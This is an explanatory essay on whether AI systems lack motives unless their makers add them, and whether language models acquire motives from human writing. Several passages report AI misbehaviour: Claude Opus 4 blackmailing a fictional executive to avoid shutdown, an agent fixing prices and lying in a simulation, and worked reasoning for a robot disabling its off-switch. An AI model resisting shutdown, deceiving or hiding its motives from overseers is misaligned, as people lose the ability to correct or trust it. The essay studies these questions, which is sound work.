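# AI systems without built-in motivations: whether they would be safe, and whether learning about motivation from human writing brings motivation with it

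## The two claims and the terms they use

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an intelligent machine would want anything, and about whether a machine that wanted nothing would be safe. Chess programs and chatbots show why this is hard to settle. A chess program "wants" to win in the loose sense that it picks the moves most likely to lead to checkmate, yet no chess engine resists being switched off one move before mate, according to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. A chatbot can write a moving plea to be left running. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company, argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement in fictional test scenarios. But when Anthropic interviewed an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, before retiring it, the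 model expressed generally neutral sentiments about its retirement.

Both halves of the contrast are disputed. The Human Progress essay argues that chatbots are as indifferent to interruption as chess engines, even when they sound invested in a conversation. On the chess side, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a machine with the goal of playing good chess already has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't play while it is off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) rejects this, arguing that a chess program searches only the space its makers define, which is the game of chess.

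The dispute involves two claims. The first is that an AI system has no motives unless its makers supply them, and that a system without motives would be safe. The second is that a system trained on human writing learns what motives are, and may acquire some by doing so.

### Motivation, drives and goals

Psychologists use "motivation" for what starts and directs behaviour. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, define it as the process that initiates, guides and maintains goal-oriented behaviour. For both machines and people, motivation can be defined similarly as whatever in a system starts, directs and sustains its behaviour towards some outcomes rather than others. The direction is essential, and *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* notes that it is difficult to imagine a motive that sets off behaviour in a completely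 nonspecific way.

The definition is functional, meaning it describes what motivation does and makes no claim about feeling. Nahum and colleagues took this approach when they asked language models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do a task, and recorded in separate sessions which of two tasks the models picked. They add that a rating does not imply inner experience. *The Missing Drive*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the same approach to creative work and examines which mechanisms in a language model play the role that intrinsic motivation plays in people. By a functional definition, even a chess program has a motivation, though a very narrow one that ends with the game.

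A drive is a lasting disposition towards a kind of outcome, such as staying in operation, that shows up across many situations. A single plea to be kept running therefore doesn't prove that a system has a drive.

A "goal-directed" system chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome and changes course when it meets obstacles. An instrumental goal is one a system pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. The standard example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Human Progress essay: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If a robot guards its off-switch so that it can deliver the coffee, staying on is an instrumental goal. The robot would have no reason to guard the switch once it had delivered the coffee and had no more tasks to do.

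### The first claim

Set out step by step, the first claim is this argument:

1. Intelligence does not include motives.
2. Human drives come from evolution, not from intelligence.
3. An AI has only the motives its makers put in.
4. A system without motives would be safe.

It follows from premises 3 and 4 alone that an AI whose makers put in no motives would be safe, however intelligent it was. Premises 1 and 2 support premise 3. If intelligence brings no motives with it, and the explanation for human motives does not apply to machines, then a machine's motives must come from somewhere else, and its makers are the obvious candidates.

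Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a public defence of the argument, comes close to stating all four premises. It defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and infers that intelligence provides the means but does not determine the goal. It says that natural selection wired the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems, it argues, never went through natural selection and so had no need of a survival instinct, which means their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The article concludes that people are unlikely to come under the control of their machines without noticing.

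"Safe" in premise 4 means only that a machine would not set out on its own to take control. It does not exclude harm through misuse or malfunction, because the same article counts weaponised AI, economic disruption and failures in life-critical applications among the real risks.

"Without motives" also has two meanings. It can describe a system whose only goal is the task its makers assigned, which is the sense Scientific American uses when it refers to the goals people set. Or it can describe a system with no goals at all. The Human Progress essay also considers this possibility, describing an intelligence that understands the world but strives for nothing in it. Taken literally, premise 4 covers only a system with no goals, although its defenders often have in mind a machine with an assigned task.

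### The second claim

The second claim concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of human writing. It is a chain of three links:

(a) Human writing teaches the concept of motivation.

(b) Using that concept well means being able to produce motivated behaviour.

(c) Producing motivated behaviour by default amounts to having the motive.

The reasoning behind (a) is that stories, letters, memoirs and forum arguments are full of people who want things, and a system that has to predict such text does better if it can work out what they want. Link (b) then follows because the system uses this knowledge to write. When it continues a story about an ambitious man, it produces what an ambitious man would say and do.

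The disputed link is (c). Even the Human Progress essay, which is sceptical about machine self-preservation, accepts most of what comes before it: people lie and manipulate, models learn from what people write, and the resulting role-play can be functionally equivalent to deception. The essay denies that this behaviour reflects a stable disposition or any intention. Part of the dispute is factual, about whether models behave this way by default or only when a scenario prompts it. Another part is about what it takes to have a desire, which philosophers disagree about.

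The two claims conflict at premise 3, because if all three links hold, a system can have a motive that none of its makers chose to give it. The claims are otherwise independent. Premise 3 could fail for reasons unrelated to human writing, and a motive learned from human writing could be harmless.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. At each position in a text, the network gives every possible token a probability. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training procedure then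 adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. A language model trained only in this way is called a base model.

Predicting text in this way takes more than knowledge of grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked answer to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has some grasp of multi-digit multiplication. To show that the same applies to motives, they use a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has wanted the same post for months. The base model wrote that David faced a dilemma between friendship and ambition, chose ambition and gave a lukewarm reference. They argue that a model has to represent what Linda and David believe, intend and desire to write that continuation. They use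 the term "persona" for a character, with traits and aims, that a language model learns to represent and write as.

A base model can serve as a crude chatbot. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, sometimes preceded by a few sample conversations, and the model writes the assistant's next turn. Commercial developers also use post-training, which is further training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. They feed the model dialogues and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

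Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, the persona in whose voice a deployed language model answers, from the network that produces the text, roughly as one would distinguish a character from its author. They think it is sensible to speak of the Assistant's goals and values, just as a reader speaks of a character's ambition, but risky to attribute goals to the network. Their theory that post-training mainly refines a character already learned from text is one of several accounts of how the Assistant and the network relate.

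To turn the chatbot into an agent, developers connect it to tools. The input includes a description of actions the model can call for, such as opening a file or sending an e-mail. When the Assistant's reply contains such a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, perhaps with another command, and the loop runs until the task is finished or someone stops it. Coding assistants use this loop to search a body of code for what they need to fulfill a request. Marks and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. At each step the network still produces the next piece of text, but some of an agent's text has effects outside the conversation.

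Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal activity along a chosen direction while it runs to see what that direction causes. If increasing activity along one direction makes the Assistant more secretive, for instance, that is evidence that the direction helps produce secretive behaviour.

### Representing, enacting and adopting a motive

Saying that a model "has" a motive can mean several things. Using three separate verbs makes the disputes over link (c) easier to follow and helps sort the evidence, but the division is not established terminology in the field.

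A system represents a motive when it has a usable concept of it. A model represents ambition if it can explain that David wrote a lukewarm reference out of ambition, or predict what he will do when Linda finds out. A system enacts a motive when it plays a role and behaves as someone with that motive would. A chatbot playing a ship's computer enacts the wish to survive when it pleads with a crew that is about to disconnect it.

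Adopting a motive is more demanding, because the motive has to guide the system by default, across situations, and even when following it means giving something up. Behaviour that appears only when the prompt gives the system that role to play is not default behaviour. Evidence that a system had adopted the motive of staying in operation would have to come from tasks with no story about shutdown, and from cases in which the system gave up something, such as success at its assigned work, to keep running.

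A single episode often fits more than one of these descriptions. In one simulation, Claude acted as an e-mail agent at a fictional company, found evidence that the executive who planned to decommission it was having an affair, and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. The Human Progress essay attributes this to narrative continuation, which is enacting in the terms above. It argues that the scenario pointed so heavily towards blackmail that a good predictor of stories would write blackmail. Anthropic writes that in its fictional tests an aversion to shutdown drove Claude Opus 4 to misbehave when it had no other options, which is closer to adopting. Transcripts of such tests are not enough to decide between the descriptions without evidence of how the model behaves in other situations and when the trade-offs differ.

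### Three meanings of "built in"

Premise 3 refers to the motives that makers "put in", which people often call "built in". "Built in" can refer to three different processes.

A programmer can make a machine act as if it had a motive without giving it one. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the other 42. The experimenters had scripted the plea, and one of them controlled the robot from another room. The robot contained nothing that worked towards staying on. Designers can also build in something more like a motive. The Sainsbury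 Wellcome Centre's *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* describes a study in which Shuvaev and colleagues added motivation to a neural network as an extra parameter. The network could then adapt its behaviour to a changed goal without relearning its environment.

Training can reward the behaviour. Developers choose what earns a high score, and the training procedure strengthens whatever in the network produced the high-scoring replies. Marks and colleagues mention helpfulness, accuracy and thoughtfulness as qualities that developers reinforce. Nobody writes the disposition down, and developers control it only indirectly, through the scoring.

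A system can also absorb the behaviour from its data. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic now believes that the self-preserving behaviour in its tests, including blackmail, originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. If so, the makers supplied the text without intending to create the motive. The company also said that later Claude models, whose training included examples of ethical reasoning and positive portrayals of AI, never resorted to blackmail.

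One system can contain all three. A deployed chatbot has absorbed its base model's training text, has gone through post-training with rewards, and often works under written instructions. The meaning of premise 3 depends on which of these count as putting a motive in. If all three count, the premise is close to true by definition, because everything in a trained system comes from its code, its training scores or its data. It is also not very reassuring, since makers could put in a motive without knowing it. If only deliberate choices count, premise 3 is a factual claim, and a single motive absorbed from the data against the makers' wishes would refute it.

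## The argument that motivation has to be put in on purpose

Neuroscientists, AI researchers, psychologists and philosophers have defended premises 1 and 2, that intelligence does not include motives and that human drives come from evolution. Some argue only that an intelligent machine need not want power, while others make the stronger claim that it need not want anything. Premise 3, that an AI has only the motives its makers put in, needs the stronger claim. If intelligence came with a motive other than the desire for power, such as curiosity, a machine could have a motive that nobody had put there.

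### Hawkins's model without wants

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins defends premise 1 in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He divides the brain into the neocortex, a folded outer sheet that makes up about three quarters of the human brain, and the older regions beneath it. The neocortex learns a model of the world, while the older regions supply fear, hunger and the sex drive. He argues that someone building an intelligent machine needs to copy only the neocortex.

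In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins said that a person's model represents what things look like, where they are relative to each other and how they behave. He had never picked up the water bottle in front of him, but he could predict that the cap would turn, make a small noise and come off. If it had turned the other way, he would have been surprised and corrected his model. A model also makes it possible to plan by imagining the results of an action before taking it. Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn such a model, so his definition doesn't include wanting anything.

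The book illustrates the division with an imagined conversation in which the older brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that two nearby places have had food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them. The older brain reacts to the word "tigers" and releases chemicals that rule out the field. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which has no wish to go anywhere but which people can use for good or bad ends.

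He expects useful machines to be more than maps. In the interview he said that an intelligent system also needs a body, physical or virtual, along with "some sort of goals" and some safeguards. His own car follows his directions but brakes when he is about to hit something, because engineers programmed it to. He also hopes that intelligent machines will one day build a habitat on Mars, and the book points out that nobody would want to send construction robots there and find them lying in the sun. He claims that goals and safeguards will not appear by themselves, and that designers will have to choose them.

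Hawkins bases his confidence on knowing the mechanism. He says a computer cannot decide to add another register (a small internal store) to itself, whatever software it runs, and he thinks a machine built like a neocortex cannot invent its own purposes either. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that engineers understood how early recommender systems worked, yet could not foresee how those systems would change societies once millions of people used them. Hawkins agreed that people could apply AI badly, but he saw that as a different problem from a machine pursuing its own purposes. His comparison with a register is weaker than he suggests, because a register is fixed hardware, whereas the behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it has learned. An engineer can understand a learning procedure completely and still not know what a machine will learn to do to achieve a goal it has been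 given.

Hawkins does fear self-replication, which he thinks needs no intelligence, as viruses show. He adds that only things that replicate can evolve. He expects drives like ours only in things that have evolved, so his case for premise 1 relies on premise 2.

### Dominance and caring

In their Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun support premise 1 by comparing animals. They argue that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, although males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. Comparing the sexes within a species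 is a good test because males and females are presumably about equally intelligent.

The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the same reasoning to people. He writes that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and he offers women as the counterexample. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this passage in an essay for Human Progress and agrees with it, but he adds in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and do not let other people tamper with their goals.

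The footnote limits what these comparisons can show. Elephants, orangutans and women differ from their male counterparts in how much they seek dominance, but all of them want food and safety. The examples are therefore good evidence that intelligence can exist without one particular motive, but not that it can exist without any.

In the abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, makes the stronger claim that computers cannot care. She argues that caring is based on needs, which are much the same for everyone, and that people's individual goals vary but are accepted only in relation to those needs. According to the heading of her essay *Robot says*, from the same year, the obstacle to all-powerful AI is that computers can't have "needs, cravings or desires". The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025)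 reports her conclusion that robots won't want to take over society because a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

Boden also objected to Omohundro's argument that a chess-playing machine already has a reason to avoid being turned off. She said that he begs the question by assuming that AI systems can care about their preservation and their goals as people do. A blogger who quotes her in *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) asks how anyone can know that a future AI won't have needs, and what is so special about silicon. He also mentions programs designed to work with other programs, in case having needs depends on being social.

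Much of this disagreement comes from two senses of "goal". For Boden, having a goal involves caring about it. In the functional sense, a system can have a goal without feeling anything. A self-driving car whose only goal is to avoid collisions might force other cars off the road because that works well, and it would be dangerous even if it didn't care about collisions. Omohundro's argument needs only the functional sense, so Boden could be right about caring and still not have answered him. Her argument does support the narrower conclusion that machines will not have felt, human-like motives, at least until someone builds a machine with needs.

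### Domestication

Many people infer from premise 2 that machines won't have drives like ours, but that follows only if machines do not evolve too. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that they do. He used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection:

- Individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Some of them survive and reproduce more than others because of those differences.
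- Offspring inherit the features that made the difference.

AI systems differ, some succeed more than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into new systems. Hendrycks reasoned that because natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, it will favour selfish AI.

In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that the conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, their temperament is partly heritable, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. People have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which has made many breeds meek and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding,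 but draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

In their account, a domesticated population differs from a wild one in who controls its reproduction. People decided what to develop and release after GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI language model. GPT-4 did not bring about its successor by copying itself and competing with other models. AI development also differs from blind evolution in that companies borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can redesign a system in one large step because they partly understand what a change will do.

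Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that competition between companies might produce dangerous and selfish AI systems even if no company intends it. They answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and an airline with a bad accident could lose its customers. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because people can use it for almost anything and engineers often can't tell why a system behaves as it does.

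They think people can still select for the traits they want despite this opacity. Farmers chose which plants and animals to breed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But in one of their own examples, some potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The breeders controlled which plants reproduced, but they did not control, or even know about, every trait the plants carried. This suggests that developers could select AI systems for helpfulness and still get some other disposition with it. The authors also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

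A second difficulty is that an AI system that understood how its developers choose between systems might hide its selfishness to be chosen. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is close to circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to want to hide anything. That would be a good reply if selection were the only possible source of selfishness, but a system could acquire its first selfish motive in another way, for instance from its training text, or because staying in operation helps it reach some other goal. Boudry and Friederich leave that last possibility aside in the paper, though Boudry rejects it in the Human Progress essay.

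The authors do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, blind selection could produce machines that resist being switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a newer paper by the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. They also warn that an AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks such an ecosystem is further off than they suggest.

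Domestication therefore adds a condition to premise 2, which is that people decide which systems get copied. As long as they do, the evolutionary explanation of human drives is a reason not to expect the same drives in machines. That explanation has no bearing on motives that come from a source other than selection.

### Byrnes: something has to steer the learning

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, accepts a two-part picture of the brain very like Hawkins's but reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. Byrnes is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the broad and flexible abilities of a person) that works on the same principles as the brain.

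Byrnes separates the two parts by whether they have to learn their job. The "Learning Subsystem" makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in advance. (The name is unrelated to steering a language model by changing its internal activity.) He avoids the terms "old brain" and "new brain" because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts.

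Some of what the Steering Subsystem does requires no learning. A mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird, and that circuit connects directly to the one for running away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error could be eaten first. The Steering Subsystem also trains the rest of the brain by sending it signals, including rewards. Byrnes uses this to explain why a human cortex and a squirrel cortex learn such different things even though their learning algorithms are roughly similar. In his simplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. Reinforcement learning in machines is similar, in that one algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the data and on what earns a reward.

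His main objection to Hawkins follows from this. Hawkins may be right that a cortex on its own would be as harmless as a map, but nobody plans to build only a cortex. A useful machine will have both parts, as Hawkins says, and its safety will depend on the part he has not tried to design. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in *A Thousand Brains*. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values. Elsewhere he identifies "us" with the model of ourselves in the neocortex, and describes us as trapped with an ignorant old brain that could ruin the better future we imagine. Byrnes replies that if the model had no goals, it could not hope for a better future or object to the old brain's plans. In his view, every motive, including noble ones such as scientific curiosity, ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem.

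Byrnes calls the sources of these rewards "innate drives". In a machine, they would be parts of the reward function, the rule that computes the score in reinforcement learning. Innate drives cause motives. They differ from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which people form by combining innate drives with what they have learned. Byrnes sorts the possible innate drives into three categories.

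Byrnes's main candidate for a drive that intelligence plausibly needs is curiosity. A machine that starts out knowing nothing can't know that exploring is useful, so something has to reward exploration from the start. Its designers could probably remove the reward once the machine had learned that seeking information helps with almost any project, such as inventing a better solar cell. A purely curious machine might still learn nothing useful, since it could go on finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds forever. Byrnes therefore suspects that it would also need a drive to attend to people, language or technology. Newborn babies seem to have a similar drive to attend to faces and speech.

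**The other human drives** include hunger, pain, disgust, the fear of spiders and the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require them, citing people who lack some of them. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science, make elaborate plans and answer questions about what is honourable, but they have no desire to be honourable themselves. This supports premise 1 for these drives. It is also less reassuring than premise 1 alone might suggest, because if he is right, intelligence brings neither the drive to dominate nor sympathy.

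A reward function can contain whatever its programmer can write down, including things that no animal has ever wanted. Byrnes is sure that a researcher who had to use reinforcement learning to build an AI that increases a bank balance would put the balance into the reward function. This would work well until the system became capable enough to find other ways of raising the number, such as borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website.

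Byrnes uses these categories to predict that brain-like AGI will by default have motives unlike those of any human. He argues that researchers want capable systems, so they will copy the Learning Subsystem and add the few drives it needs to become intelligent. They will probably leave out sympathy and altruism, because nobody knows how the brain produces them and a machine can be capable without them. They will also use invented drives, because these are easy to write and give good results while the systems are still weak. Good intentions would not be enough to change this, he argues, because nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that reliably makes an AI want to do what its supervisor wants.

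The prediction rests partly on a forecast of how researchers will behave, and it concerns a type of machine that doesn't exist yet. Language models fit the three categories badly. A base model learns from human writing, with no reward for what happens in the world, and if it picks up human-like motives from that writing, none of the categories covers how it got them. Byrnes's reasons for expecting alien motives are strongest for systems that learn mainly from a reward function.

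Byrnes also accepts part of premise 3, since he agrees with Hawkins that a machine's motives come from something its makers supply. Hawkins concludes that the makers will decide what the machine wants. Byrnes thinks they will decide only what the reward function contains, and that the motives the machine develops as a result may surprise them. He therefore denies the other part of the premise, that the motives will be the ones the makers chose.

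### An artificial neocortex with two goals

Hawkins states that the neocortex creates no goals by itself, but he does not fully argue for this. A longer version of the argument draws on research into emotion and has two premises: emotions originate outside the neocortex, and the neocortex needs them to create and reach goals. If both are true, a neocortex cut off from the rest of the brain would have no goals of its own.

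The evidence about where emotions originate is fairly direct. Researchers who stimulated regions deep in the brain found seven basic emotional systems, for seeking, lust, rage, fear, panic, care and play, and there is evidence that all mammals share them. The evidence that goals need emotions is weaker. Some of it comes from brain-damaged patients who keep their intellect but make disastrous decisions, or none, and some from virtual-reality examples. In one, someone on a simulated roller coaster intends to enjoy the ride to the end, but begins to feel sick and takes the goggles off. Without the nausea, they would not have formed the goal of stopping.

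The roller coaster example shows that an emotion can create a goal in a person, but not that goals require emotions. That stronger conclusion depends on the claim that an isolated neocortex only builds and consults models, which is close to the conclusion itself. Even if the claim is true of the human neocortex, it may not hold for machines. A chess program selects moves that lead towards checkmate without any emotion, because its programmers gave it a rule for scoring positions.

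Defenders of this argument propose an AI "tool" that answers questions in one field, such as medicine or engineering. It would have an artificial neocortex but no emotions. When an answer depended on preferences, the tool would ask its users for theirs. People would evaluate its answers and supervise any action based on them. The defenders conclude that it would never try to harm anyone and would not mind being turned off.

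Although the artificial neocortex has no goals, the rest of the tool has two permanent ones, to learn about the world and to answer questions. To make the tool learn, the designers would have to add a form of curiosity, the drive that Byrnes thinks intelligence probably needs. This would consist of a detector for new experiences and a monitor that checks whether the tool is making progress, so that it doesn't get stuck on something unlearnable. The designers would also give the tool a rule for abandoning questions it can't answer.

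Another claim in the proposal is that the steps toward an answer are not subgoals, because the tool does not fix them in advance and they don't last. That would be an important difference from an agent with long-term plans. But a tool that tries another approach when the first one fails is goal-directed in the functional sense, at least while it works on the question. The proposal also includes supervision and repeated testing, which are meant to catch unintended goals that a tool could learn from its human teachers. These checks would be unnecessary if a machine could have only the motives that its designers chose.

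### How far intelligence and motives come apart

LeCun, one of the best-known defenders of premise 1, has also proposed a design with built-in motivation. His 2022 plan for autonomous machines, published three years after the Scientific American article, includes a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", a component that scores how undesirable a situation is for the machine. The machine acts to keep this score low. This is consistent with the article, where the claim is that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, but it means that LeCun's argument is about who chooses the motives.

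Designers have a general reason to build in motivation. A model of the world can predict what will happen if a machine goes along the river or crosses the field, but choosing between them also requires a way to rank the options. Aiming for accuracy doesn't provide that ranking when the predictions are about the machine's own actions, because the machine can make either "I will move my arm" or "I will keep still" come true by acting accordingly. The same problem comes up inside a long piece of reasoning, where a system has to decide which approach to try next and when to give up on one. A person can do the ranking by asking each question and judging each answer, but then the person is supplying the direction and the machine is less autonomous.

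The claim that intelligence does not fix which motives a system has is easy to confuse with the claim that a capable system can lack motives altogether. There is good evidence for the first claim: equally intelligent animals differ in how much they seek dominance, people without ordinary social instincts can be highly intelligent, and the same learning algorithm can master different games. The second claim does not follow from the first, just as the fact that a car can be any colour does not show that it can lack a colour. The best candidates for a system without motives are passive ones, such as Hawkins's map, and someone else has to decide what to do.

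Premise 1 is thus well supported if it means that intelligence does not include any particular human motive, but much less so if it means that a machine could act capably on its own with nothing to direct it. Premise 2 explains well why people have the drives they do, but it doesn't rule out a machine getting its drives in some other way. Neither gives premise 3 the support it needs. Makers who want a machine to act by itself will have to give it something that ranks outcomes, and the two premises do not guarantee that the machine will end up with only the motives its makers intended.

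## How goals can arise without anyone adding them

Premise 3, read as a claim about what makers deliberately choose, fails if a machine can acquire motives that nobody chose. Human writing is one possible source of such motives, but a machine could also acquire them without it. It could start pursuing something its makers never mentioned because it worked out that this would help it reach the goal they gave it. Training could also strengthen an unintended motive that produces the same high-scoring behaviour as the intended one.

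### Reasoning from a given goal

Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, explains why. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. For a chess robot, those actions include staying on and taking extra energy and computing power, which would help it play better. The robot also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed. For example, a machine that loved books would do terribly, by its present standard, if an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them.

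The argument requires a machine that can predict the effects of its actions and compare all outcomes on one scale, which economists call a utility function. Omohundro defends the single scale with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore travel in circles forever without ending up better off. He expects self-improving machines to find and remove such inconsistencies. Existing chess engines search only the game of chess, so they can't predict the effects of their actions outside it. The fact that they don't resist being unplugged therefore doesn't show that a machine that can predict what people will do wouldn't resist.

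Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot can be worked through with numbers. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that nothing else has any value for it, and that there is a 10 per cent chance someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it will certainly deliver the coffee, but the short delay reduces the value by 0.02, which leaves 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A robot that chooses the option with the higher expected value will therefore disable the switch.

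This purely instrumental reason to stay on would not justify disabling the switch if the chance of interruption were below 2 per cent, because the system would lose more than it gained.

### The 2019 exchange

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an argument among researchers in the comments after LeCun posted his *Scientific American* article on Facebook in 2019. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying on. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Because pressing the button carries no penalty, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing it, however small the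 risk of interruption. Russell said the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

LeCun gave five replies:

1. The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Designers would have to be very stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. They could add new terms to the objective when they discovered bad behaviour.
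4. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

Only the first reply is about whether the unplanned goal arises, and it implies that the goal exists until the coffee arrives. The other four are about whether people could prevent or contain the behaviour. They may be good reasons not to fear the robot, but they do not support premise 3.

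LeCun added that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, and cited the lack of dominance behaviour in non-social animals such as orangutans. He is partly right in the coffee example. Staying on is worth only 0.10 to the robot, the part of the coffee's value that is at risk, but that is still five times what it loses by disabling the switch.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan. People might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and a robot powerful enough to ignore these risks could find other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell answered that he had defined the model so that the plan was optimal, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. In the coffee example, if the risk of retaliation raised the penalty for disabling the switch from 0.02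 to 0.15, disabling it would be worth 0.85 and the robot would leave it alone. But the robot's good behaviour would then depend on its weakness, and could end if it became more capable.

Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, said the disagreement was about whether people can give machines the right objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Russell cited Facebook, which had optimised for clicks and later stopped, as evidence that people do choose bad objectives. LeCun thought this was unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. He concluded that designers must be able to update objectives, and that he and Russell perhaps differed on the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could modify.

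Omohundro's argument implies that a robot that values only coffee has the same reason to stop people from changing its goal as to stop them from switching it off, because either would mean no coffee. LeCun's remedy of changing the goal therefore works most reliably on systems that cannot anticipate the change, or whose objectives make them indifferent to it.

### Goals with conditions attached

In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry replies that designers should build in such objectives from the start. He argues that an AI's goals should be conditional and time-limited, so that it pursues a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. Designers could also add a clause that cuts the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming.

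A deadline limits how long the coffee robot has a reason to protect itself. If coffee counts only before noon, that reason disappears at noon, but at ten to twelve leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90 and disabling it 0.98. Pursuing the goal "only while running" doesn't change these values if a robot that is off scores zero. If being switched off also counts as 1, however, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.00 and disabling it is still worth 0.98, so the robot leaves it alone. Boudry's non-resistance clause also works, because it reduces the value of disabling the switch to zero or less.

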